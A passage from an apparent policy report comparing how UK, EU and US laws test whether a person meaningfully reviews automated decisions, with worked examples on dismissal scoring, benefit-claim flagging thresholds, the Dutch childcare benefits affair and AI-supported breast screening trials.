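The draft also limits what counts as a decision. If a business chooses which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the business made the decision. But a lettings platform makes an automated decision when its software evaluates people's rental history to determine who may let a property. A program that pays benefits by a simple fixed rule may therefore settle a claim without making a "decision" in the ICO's sense. Temporary measures can also qualify, and one of the ICO's examples is freezing a bank account over suspected fraud,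 which resembles HMRC's suspensions of Child Benefit.

The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now generally allows them if the institution tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to specially protected data, such as health data. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the new wording as a clarification of the regulator's earlier position and lets employers choose between involving a person consistently and applying the safeguards. An employer that wrongly believes its managers are meaningfully involved may do neither. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the ICO found recruitment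 tools that were described as decision support but were making the decisions.

The ICO does not appear to have published final guidance by early October 2026. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presents the text as a consultation draft, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). For now, the statute's wording is binding, and the five criteria are the ICO's provisional interpretation of it.

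### California's "primarily relies"

California's new test applies only to employers. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, prohibits them from "relying solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. The governor signed the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States.

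Further duties apply if the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists these as human review, notice to the worker and access to data. According to Allwork.Space, a human reviewer must investigate independently and corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

The Act doesn't define "primarily relies". Suppose a manager deciding on a dismissal gives a score 40% of the weight, a supervisor's report 35% and attendance records 25%. The score is the largest factor but carries less than half the weight, so the employer has to investigate if "primarily" means "more than anything else", but not if it means "more than half". A court could also consider whether the manager would have dismissed the worker without the score, which may lead to a different result. Managers don't actually assign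 percentages, so employers and workers will have to argue from indirect evidence about how much the score mattered.

It may be equally hard to tell what counts as corroboration. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's own output, peer reviews and witness interviews. A personnel file is weak corroboration if its warnings came from the same system. For example, three written warnings are not independent evidence if a manager issued each one because of a low score from that system.

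### "A principal basis" in US federal agencies

US federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on certain interests, including civil rights, access to employment and access to government services. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so using an AI score might count as high-impact even if a personnel file was just as important to the decision.

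An agency can't avoid the classification by adding human oversight. The memorandum presumes that some uses, including decisions about hiring and termination, are high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must document its reasons. An agency may still use AI for high-impact purposes if it adopts minimum safeguards, such as testing and an impact assessment, or obtains a waiver.

The fullest explanation of "principal basis" is in Kupor (2026), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment. He calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", so an agency should identify what actually supplied the justification for a decision. If an official reviews the underlying documents and bases her reasons on them, the AI output generally isn't a principal basis. If she skips that review and simply accepts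 the outputs, they are a principal basis, even if she formally approved each one. Kupor is especially cautious about recommendations against an applicant, and would treat the use as high-impact if the official's written reasons merely restate the system's.

Kupor's guidance concerns hiring, not dismissal, and is not an official determination by the Office of Management and Budget. It also appears in a memo that urges agencies to adopt AI. One weakness is that good reasons can justify a decision without having caused it. An official could start with the system's rejection of an applicant, search the file for support and write convincing reasons for a decision she might never have reached without the system. Kupor tries to prevent this by requiring that she would reach the same result from the source documents themselves, but nobody can verify that from her written reasons alone.

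### Two minutes with a score and a personnel file

A hypothetical warehouse company uses a system that scores workers from 0 to 100 and recommends dismissing anyone below 30. When a worker scores 22, his manager opens the score and his personnel file, and dismisses him two minutes later. We can compare the tests by assuming that each applies to the company, although M-25-21 binds only federal agencies.

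None of the tests sets a minimum time for review. In two minutes she could read a one-page file and notice a final warning for violence, but she couldn't read 60 pages or check how the system arrived at 22.

| Test | What matters | The two-minute dismissal | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, applied to the manager's step | Whether a person really made the final decision | Probably not solely automated, if she considered the file and could refuse | Logs of what she opened; her power to refuse |
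| SCHUFA, if an outside firm supplies the score | Whether the employer draws strongly on the score | The score may itself be the decision | Her reasons; how managers treat other low scores |
| UK law | Whether human involvement was meaningful | Uncertain; two minutes makes it doubtful | Her training and authority; a record of what she considered |
| SB 947 | Whether the employer relied solely or primarily on the output | Probably not sole reliance; if primary, two minutes is hardly an investigation | Investigation notes; where the file's contents came from |
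| M-25-21 | Whether the output was a principal basis | Presumed high-impact | Reasons that she can trace to the source documents |

Although SCHUFA concerned credit scoring, it is relevant to this dismissal because the question the CJEU answered covered ending a contract as well as making one. On the Leipzig reading, the worker would only need to show a risk that employers let the score determine dismissals, whereas in Munich or Nuremberg he would have to prove that the score determined his own dismissal.

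The tests diverge further if the manager takes more care. Suppose she has the training and authority to reject the recommendation and spends two hours on the case. She studies the data behind the score and finds nothing against the worker in his file, but dismisses him because she trusts the system. Under the ICO's draft, this looks like meaningful involvement. Yet she has drawn strongly on the score, so if an outside firm supplied it, that firm may have made an automated decision under SCHUFA. In California, she has primarily relied on an output she couldn't corroborate, and in a federal agency the output would be a principal basis for the dismissal. Her care helps under the UK test, but it doesn't reduce the score's weight in the outcome, which matters under the others.

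Now suppose the file documents three serious safety breaches, but the manager dismisses the worker without opening it. She has merely adopted the recommendation, so the dismissal is probably solely automated under Article 22 and UK law. It also looks like sole reliance in California, and Kupor would treat the score as a principal basis because she reviewed nothing else. But if the worker sued an outside scoring firm in Nuremberg, the firm could argue that the breaches explain the dismissal, much as the judges there pointed to the claimant's payment defaults. Without a log, he would struggle to prove that his manager never read about the breaches.

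Statistics on how often managers follow the system can help, but they are easy to misread. If managers dismissed 190 of the 200 workers who scored below 30, that would look like the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. But the scores and the files may reflect the same misconduct, in which case managers would have dismissed most of these workers anyway. Cases where the score and the file conflict are more informative. Suppose 20 of the 200 workers had clean files. If managers dismissed 19 of them, the score probably determined the outcome, but if they dismissed only ten, the files evidently made a difference. Even this is evidence of a general practice, and the German appeal courts would still want to know what happened in the worker's own case.

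The employer holds nearly all of this evidence. The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, and Kupor wants a hiring official's independent conclusion in the file. A worker suing a scoring firm under the German approach has such a record only if his employer kept one and he can obtain it. He bears the burden of proof, so not having the record counts against him.

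## Laws that admit AI only in a limited role

Some laws allow an AI system, or apply lighter rules to it, only if it does a limited part of the job. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its high-risk duties if they do narrow or preparatory work. US law doesn't treat certain clinical software as a medical device if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. Illinois and California reserve particular tasks for licensed professionals. The organisation that sells or uses the tool is usually the first to judge whether the tool's role is limited enough, and it saves money by deciding that the role qualifies.

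### Why human review doesn't change the EU classification

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The list also includes evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the imaginary benefits office would be using a high-risk system if it were in the EU. The provider, usually the developer, would have to assess and reduce the system's risks, make sure it performs accurately and allow for human oversight.

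Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a system for assessing benefit claims stays in the high-risk category even if a caseworker approves every award. Human involvement "has no effect" on whether a use is on the list, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether or not anyone checks the results. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if oversight took a system out of the category, a provider could escape the other high-risk rules by meeting the oversight requirement.

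The human role can still help the provider show that the system's task is preparatory, for example when a caseworker assesses the claim and the system only files the documents. It doesn't help show this if the system makes the assessment and a person is added to approve it.

The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so it could try to avoid the high-risk category through its choice of wording. The European Commission does not accept terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if the provider's examples and marketing promote them. A general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Even a consistent exclusion doesn't prevent a customer from asking the system which claims to refuse, but a customer that changes the system's purpose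 like this may take on the provider's duties.

Providers don't have to apply this classification yet. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated since, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard by October 2026. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

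Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July and that the Commission had not adopted a final version. The Commission plans to adopt one by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The final guidelines won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

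### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The rationale for all four is that a system with such a limited task doesn't materially influence the outcome. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They do not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product.

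**Narrow procedural task.** A program that sorts university applications by level of study can qualify, because it reads a fact from the form without judging the applicant. A program that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not qualify. The Commission would also accept a program that detects incomplete forms and starts returning them to applicants. That is generous, because if the program wrongly marks a page as missing from a benefits claim, the claimant goes unpaid until somebody corrects the mistake, even though nobody has judged whether she is entitled.

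**Improving finished human work.** A system can qualify if it flags errors or contradictions in work that a person has completed, but not if it checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different one. The improvement also must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. A program that makes a refusal letter clearer after a caseworker has refused the claim fits, but one that writes the refusal before the caseworker decides doesn't, because there is no finished work to improve. Error-checking is harder to classify, because a caseworker who learns from the system that she counted a claimant's rent twice will probably change the award. The exemption makes sense here only if the system identifies the error and leaves her to redo the decision.

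**Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The Commission's example is a system that analyses completed eligibility checks for quality assurance, without proposing outcomes on live cases or evaluating staff. A system that infers criteria from old decisions and proposes a new assessment falls outside the exemption. If the system finds a discrepancy, a person must review it properly, considering the original evidence as well as the system's finding, before anyone changes the original assessment. Human review can't take a use off the Annex III list, but it is a condition of this exemption. The comparison can still do harm if the old pattern was wrong. For example, if an office has refused too many claims for years, the system would report its fairest caseworkers as deviating from the pattern.

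**Preparatory task.** A system can qualify if it gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines before she assesses a claim, but not if it evaluates the claim or recommends a specific outcome. This excludes recommendations in this report's sense, however carefully a person reviews them. The line doesn't quite match the rationale about influence, because a reference to a provision the official had overlooked could reverse her decision, while recommending the outcome she would have chosen anyway changes nothing. In practice the exemption depends on whether the output evaluates the particular case, which is easier to check than how much it influenced her.

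### Profiling and systems in several parts

None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people in the GDPR's sense, which means using their personal data to evaluate them. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions. It might have qualified for an exemption, but it doesn't because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. By contrast, a customs system that assesses a consignment's risk from its route and contents doesn't profile anyone.

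This rule matters most for flags. A system that flags claims as probably fraudulent predicts how claimants have behaved, so it is very likely profiling them, even if it never proposes an outcome. Flagging a form because one box is empty is not profiling. Calling both outputs "flags" would hide this difference, which determines whether the high-risk duties apply.

A provider might also try to qualify for the exemption by splitting the work among several programs. Suppose it sells the benefits office one program that extracts a claimant's income, another that finds the relevant rule and a third that fills in the award. The first two might look exempt on their own, but the Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influences the decision. It would do the same for AI agents that work through linked actions. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely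 separable and doesn't contribute to outputs that materially influence the individual case.

### Clinical software whose basis a doctor can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients, if it meets four conditions:

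- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional; and
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the developer doesn't intend her to rely primarily on it.

A system that makes a specific recommendation does not qualify for the EU's preparatory exemption, but the US exclusion explicitly covers recommendations. The clinician's role is also central to the US test. That test resembles the "primarily relies" test in California's SB 947, but it depends on what the developer intends and makes possible rather than on what an employer actually does.

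The FDA explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe the software's logic and data in plain language, explain how they validated it and tell the clinician when relevant patient information is missing. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to meet the last condition, because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendations.

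The revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that recommends a single course of action. The 2022 version treated such software as a device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, the doctor sees no alternative on the screen that might alert her to the mistake.

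A doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may review it poorly. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could see the system's sources, but some still abandoned correct answers when the system was wrong.

### Tasks reserved for licensed professionals

Illinois and California regulate professional work more than the AI products used in it. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling and billing, and supplementary ones, such as keeping therapy notes. If the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first consent in writing.

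The Illinois Act prohibits therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not use AI to detect emotions or mental states, even if they review the results. The Act therefore allows some recommendations but prohibits some flags. A model like the Department for Work and Pensions' system for finding urgent messages might be unlawful if a therapist used it to detect despair in clients' emails. One can defend the ban on detecting emotions on the ground that machines read them unreliably, but it also prevents a therapist from using a flag merely to decide whom to call first.

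California's AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. Legislators narrowed its main duty several times. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) describes a March version that barred AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment. By late April, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the bill instead barred clinical decisions based "solely" on a system's output and required professionals to exercise independent judgment when approving decisions based on that output.

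The governor signed a weaker version of the bill on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires providers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgment. The law doesn't require the professional to exercise that judgment in any particular case, and it doesn't define reasonable steps. A hospital that lets doctors reject every recommendation but gives them 20 seconds for each could argue that it has complied. A regulator could reply that nobody can exercise judgment in 20 seconds. The California Hospital Association had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and its *Bill Tracker* lists it as neutral on the amended version.

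Mia Bonta, the legislator who wrote the bill, had warned against relying on human review. She cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they were given advice from a systematically biased model, even though they were presumably free to disagree with it.

AB 1979 also contains two firmer rules. A provider may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Without the second rule, a simple requirement for human involvement could be met by an unlicensed assistant who adjusts a patient's medication on an AI system's instructions, even though no qualified person has made the decision. The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as appointment reminders. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a vendor's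 article, Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*.

### The incentive to call a tool preparatory

These rules reward developers for building tools with a limited role, which is part of the rules' purpose. A developer may remove a risk score to qualify for the EU exemption, or have the tool show its sources to satisfy the FDA. But the developer can save as much money by changing only the tool's description.

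Suppose, using invented figures, that complying with the high-risk rules costs a provider €200,000, and that a provider caught mislabelling a system must pay that cost plus a €1.8 million penalty. Mislabelling is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. The calculation leaves out lost customers and harm to the people affected, but it shows why a large penalty does little to deter mislabelling if regulators seldom check for it.

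| Rule | Who first judges the tool's role | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3) | Provider | Registration, written assessment, marketing and the system's outputs |
| FDA exclusion | Developer | Labelling, marketing and whether the software shows its basis |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapist or company offering therapy | Advertisements, consent forms and client records |
| AB 1979 | Hospital, clinic or practice | Professionals' conduct and how staff use the tool |

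EU regulators will have the best starting point for enforcement. A provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment of which condition applies and why the system doesn't profile people, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration duty, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps it in a simpler form. Authorities can request the assessment, order the provider to comply and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. An authority could compare the assessment with the sales brochure, then run sample cases to see whether a tool described as "preparatory" produces scores or recommendations.

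The FDA has no equivalent list, because a developer that concludes its software isn't a device doesn't have to register it. The agency therefore has to find doubtful products through marketing, complaints or its own enquiries. It can bring excluded software back under device regulation by formal order if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

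Illinois's professional regulator can investigate violations and impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each one. It can easily find an advertisement for an AI therapist, but will have much more difficulty establishing whether a therapist read a treatment plan before approving it. California's licensing boards face a similar problem. They can discipline professionals and seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The Medical Board of California expects minor enforcement costs, but litigation costs could be major if it pursues an injunction, and this may discourage it from bringing a doubtful case.

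A tool's design can make its label much easier to check. If a program can only return provisions from a fixed list of benefit rules, an inspector can confirm fairly quickly that it doesn't recommend refusals. If the provider has only instructed a general chatbot not to recommend refusals, the inspector has to test it with many claims and read the logs of what caseworkers asked.

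## Flagging: selecting cases without deciding them

Flagging is the most limited permission, and an office can easily confirm that its system flags claims without proposing outcomes. It is harder to tell whether a flag has in effect decided something, because that depends on what happens both to people whose claims the system flags and to people whose claims it doesn't.

### From a score to an open file

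A flagging system gives each case a score, usually an estimate of how likely it is that something is wrong. The office sets a threshold, and every case that scores above it joins a queue. A person then opens and checks each case in the queue. Only the scoring needs AI. When the office sets the threshold, it trades off false flags, which send correct claims to a caseworker, against missed cases, which are wrong claims that score too low for anyone to open.

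Suppose the imaginary benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Its system flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flags are right. The other 9,415 claims go unopened, and ten of them are wrong.

Only 15% of flagged claims are wrong, even though the system catches nine in ten wrong claims. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces hundreds of flags. A caseworker will open six or seven flagged files for each wrong claim she finds.

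Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Threshold | Wrong claims caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Wrong claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60 | 99 | 38% | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| Loose | 97 | 1,485 | 6% | 3 |

Staffing often determines the threshold, as with the ranked list of 400 claims described earlier. If the office can open only 159 files, it has to use the strict threshold and miss 40 wrong claims.

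### The claims nobody opens

A caseworker opens every flagged claim, so the office learns which flags were false but not which wrong claims went unflagged. It could open some unflagged claims at random, but so few of them are wrong that a small sample would reveal very little.

If the system missed ten wrong claims, a random check of 500 of the 9,415 unflagged claims would have a 58% chance of finding none of them. If it missed 30, the chance would still be about one in five. An office that finds no errors in 500 files can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 55 of the unflagged claims are wrong. If 55 were wrong, the system would be catching 62% of wrong claims instead of 90%.

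The office would need to check about 2,400 unflagged claims, four times as many as it flagged, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Few offices that bought a system to reduce checking will want to do that.

### When a flag works as a decision

A flag can itself impose a burden, as when HMRC's travel-data matches led straight to suspensions of Child Benefit. Suppose the benefits office freezes payment on every flagged claim, each worth £92 a week, for the three weeks it takes a caseworker to review it. It then withholds £136,620 from 495 people who are entitled to their money to hold back at most £24,840 from the other 90. Even if the caseworker judges every file correctly, those 495 people have already gone three weeks without payment. The EDPS makes the same point about systems that pick out people for arrest and search, where a person may be harmed before an officer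 assesses the case and releases them. An investigation is also a burden. Someone who has to find two years of bank statements loses time and probably sleeps badly, even if the office then closes the case.

A case that isn't flagged can be settled by default, like one ranked low on the list, because nobody looks at it. Some of the ten missed claims may be overpaid and others underpaid. People who are underpaid are unlikely to complain, because nothing has alerted them to the error.

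Reducing one problem worsens the other, because a looser threshold misses fewer people but puts more people through a check. The office can therefore reasonably use a loose threshold only if a flag burdens the claimant very little.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on information they supply. In the 2010s the Dutch benefits agency, then part of the tax administration, wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that could run to thousands of euros. From April 2013 to November 2019 it also used a risk model every month to select applications for childcare and housing allowances for staff to check by hand.

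The finance ministry described the model to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The model compared each draft award with past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect, then gave it a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The agency sent the highest-scoring applications to its staff, in numbers that depended on how many staff were free. Staff saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, and they alone decided whether the applicant was entitled.

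On paper, the model only flagged applications. But the agency held back payment while an application waited. New applicants sometimes went without an allowance for several months, and the ministry accepted that this could put them in financial difficulty. People who already received an allowance kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

The model used Dutch nationality as one of its indicators and raised the score of applicants who lacked it. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled this unlawful and discriminatory in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Nationality alone could not produce a high score, and the agency had dropped the indicator before the ruling because it no longer helped to predict errors.

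The model's selections were skewed in other ways too. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) compared some 79,000 people whom staff had checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the allowances. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. The ministry also found that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality, so deleting the nationality field might not have removed nationality's influence. People on low incomes receive the largest allowances, which explained part of the pattern, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

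*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, an official study published in December 2024, examined what happened next. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of cases. That rate is far higher than the 15% in the claims example, but until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law so strictly that staff could stop and reclaim a childcare allowance because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of her own contribution. A correction showed only that a file had failed this check, and the parent may still have had a right to help. The agency also used the results as new training examples, so the severity of the checks probably affected later scores.

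The study compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that the agency had selected by other means, and found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly. Staff telephoned applicants or third parties in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They were supposed to send a reminder before stopping an allowance for lack of documents. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a first request, they sent one to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the comparison group.

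This finding offers limited reassurance because both groups consisted of people the agency had already marked as high-risk. The childcare comparison group contained applicants with large allowances, and the housing comparison group turned out to be unsuitable. The study can show that the model's flags led to much the same treatment as other flags, but not how these people would have fared if nobody had flagged them. It also didn't judge whether the model was right to select them. About 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected are now officially recognized as victims of the affair.

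After checking an application, staff could also add a label that sent every later application or change from the same person to a manual check. They did so in 233 of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The agency also passed risk scores to teams investigating organised abuse of allowances, and used them in work on terrorist financing. In December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that investigations of organised abuse did not use the model, and it corrected this four months later. The consultancy PwC found in 2023 that sharing the scores had not directly caused any allowances to be corrected or stopped.

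The model was only one cause of the affair. The House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed laws that treated small mistakes as fraud, an agency that acted unlawfully and courts that failed to protect people. It also concluded that sharing unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse. The model helped determine who would face a system in which a family could lose its allowance over a missing document. The same ranking would have done much less damage if a fairer check had followed it.

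### A trial of sorting in breast screening

Breast screening is a much better test of sorting, because researchers can eventually find out about many of the missed cases. In standard European practice, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* notes that the program also highlighted suspicious areas, so the radiologists could see part of its output.

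An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists recalled 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the other group, and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, in a later analysis, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

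The researchers also counted interval cancers, because finding more cancers doesn't show how many the screening missed. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the woman's next screening is due (or within two years of her last one). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more, and that upper limit is just inside the 20% increase the researchers had agreed in advance to tolerate.

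Screening with AI caught 80.5% of all screen-detected and interval cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, a significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Gommers and colleagues suggest that health services may consider adopting AI screening.

These results are good evidence for this way of sorting, but they don't support leaving low-scoring cases unopened, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. In a similar arrangement at the benefits office, one caseworker would check every claim and a second would also check the flagged ones. The trial also can't separate the effect of the sorting from that of the highlighting.

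The number of interval cancers is also an imperfect measure of missed cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 119 of them from a Swiss programme. Radiologists could see signs of cancer on the original mammogram in only 37 cases. The rest showed no abnormality even in hindsight, so a more careful reader would probably not have caught them. But because MASAI assigned women at random, such cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so the comparison is still fair.

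A software update can change the sorting even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of the program on Norwegian mammograms with known outcomes. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. After such an update, an office's old figures for false flags and missed cases no longer describe its current queue.

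### No adverse step on a flag alone

The most direct protection is a rule that the office treats a flagged claimant like any other until a person has found something wrong. The office can enforce part of this rule by running the system under an account that cannot stop payments. The Dutch agency could have followed such a rule and checked the same applications while parents received their money.

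The rule is hard to apply to new claims, because the claimant is not yet receiving anything and waiting is itself adverse. But paying before checking can lead to large repayments later, and the Dutch agency wanted to catch errors before payment to spare parents from these. Its practice of continuing the old amount while it checked a requested increase was a reasonable compromise, but it did not help new applicants. For them, an office could set a deadline after which it pays provisionally, and limit how much it can later reclaim from someone who made an honest mistake.

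Offices can also evade the rule without breaking it. A letter asking for documents within 14 days isn't formally an adverse step. But if the office stops payment when no reply comes, a claimant in hospital loses her money because of a flag and a missed letter. To prevent this, the office would have to treat an unanswered letter as a reason to try again, and record something wrong with the claim itself before it stops payment.

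### Hiding the score from the investigator

If a caseworker knows that a claim scored 0.97, she may look for reasons to agree, which is known as automation bias. Hiding the score makes her more likely to form her own view. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Cases the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

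But even when the score is hidden, a caseworker whose whole queue comes from the risk model knows that each claim was flagged as suspect. The Dutch staff knew neither the score nor the reason for selection, and this did not protect applicants, because the problem was the rules staff applied to the cases they received.

Hiding the reason for a flag also makes the caseworker's check slower. If she knows that the declared rent doesn't match the landlord's figure, she can ask one question. Otherwise she has to check the whole claim, and each extra document she requests is another thing the claimant can fail to send. She also can't tell the claimant why the office is asking. It may be better to show her the discrepancy and withhold the score, though in many models no single discrepancy explains the result. MASAI showed radiologists where to look and still got good results, so hiding everything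 isn't always necessary.

### Random cases in the queue

An office can make a flag less suggestive by adding claims chosen at random, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with its control group for advances. But a few random claims make little difference. If the office adds 65 unflagged claims to its 585 flagged ones, the share of wrong claims in the queue falls only from 15% to 14%. Adding 585 lowers it to 8%, but doubles the work and puts another 585 people, nearly all of them with correct claims, through a check they would otherwise have avoided. This is easier to justify if the check is light. Staff may also learn to recognise the random claims, for instance because they are simpler, and then adding them no longer makes the flag less suggestive.

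Random cases are more useful as a measurement. If the office retrains its system only on claims the system flagged, the system gets no examples from the claims it passed over, so it will keep missing any group it wrongly ignores. Random cases also test the check itself. Suppose staff correct 65% of flagged claims. If they correct only 5% of random claims, the system is flagging claims that differ from the rest. If they correct 50% of random claims, the main problem is the check, which about half of all claims would fail.

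The comparison helps only if someone acts on it. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the Dutch agency also reviewed randomly selected applications over the years and used technical evaluations to refine the model. But the ministry concluded that the agency had not reflected enough on the model's purpose or its output as a whole, and had only really done so at the end of 2019. If staff judge random cases by an unfair standard, that standard will also enter the training data.

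### Auditing unflagged cases

Since 500 claims are too few to measure how many wrong claims a system misses, an office can add up its checks over time. If the system misses ten wrong claims in each batch of 10,000, and the office checks 500 unflagged claims per batch, it will find about six of them on average over 12 batches. That is enough to notice if the system misses far more than expected, but not to tell whether it misses ten per batch or 15. The total also means little if the office changed the system, the threshold or the benefit rules during that time.

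A check can find more missed claims by looking where errors are likely. Suppose six of the ten missed claims are among the 1,000 that scored just below the threshold. Opening 500 of those would find about three, six times as many as a fully random check. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial that used a similar approach. The trial invited women whose mammogram screening result was negative but whose AI score was in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned participants to either an MRI scan or no scan.

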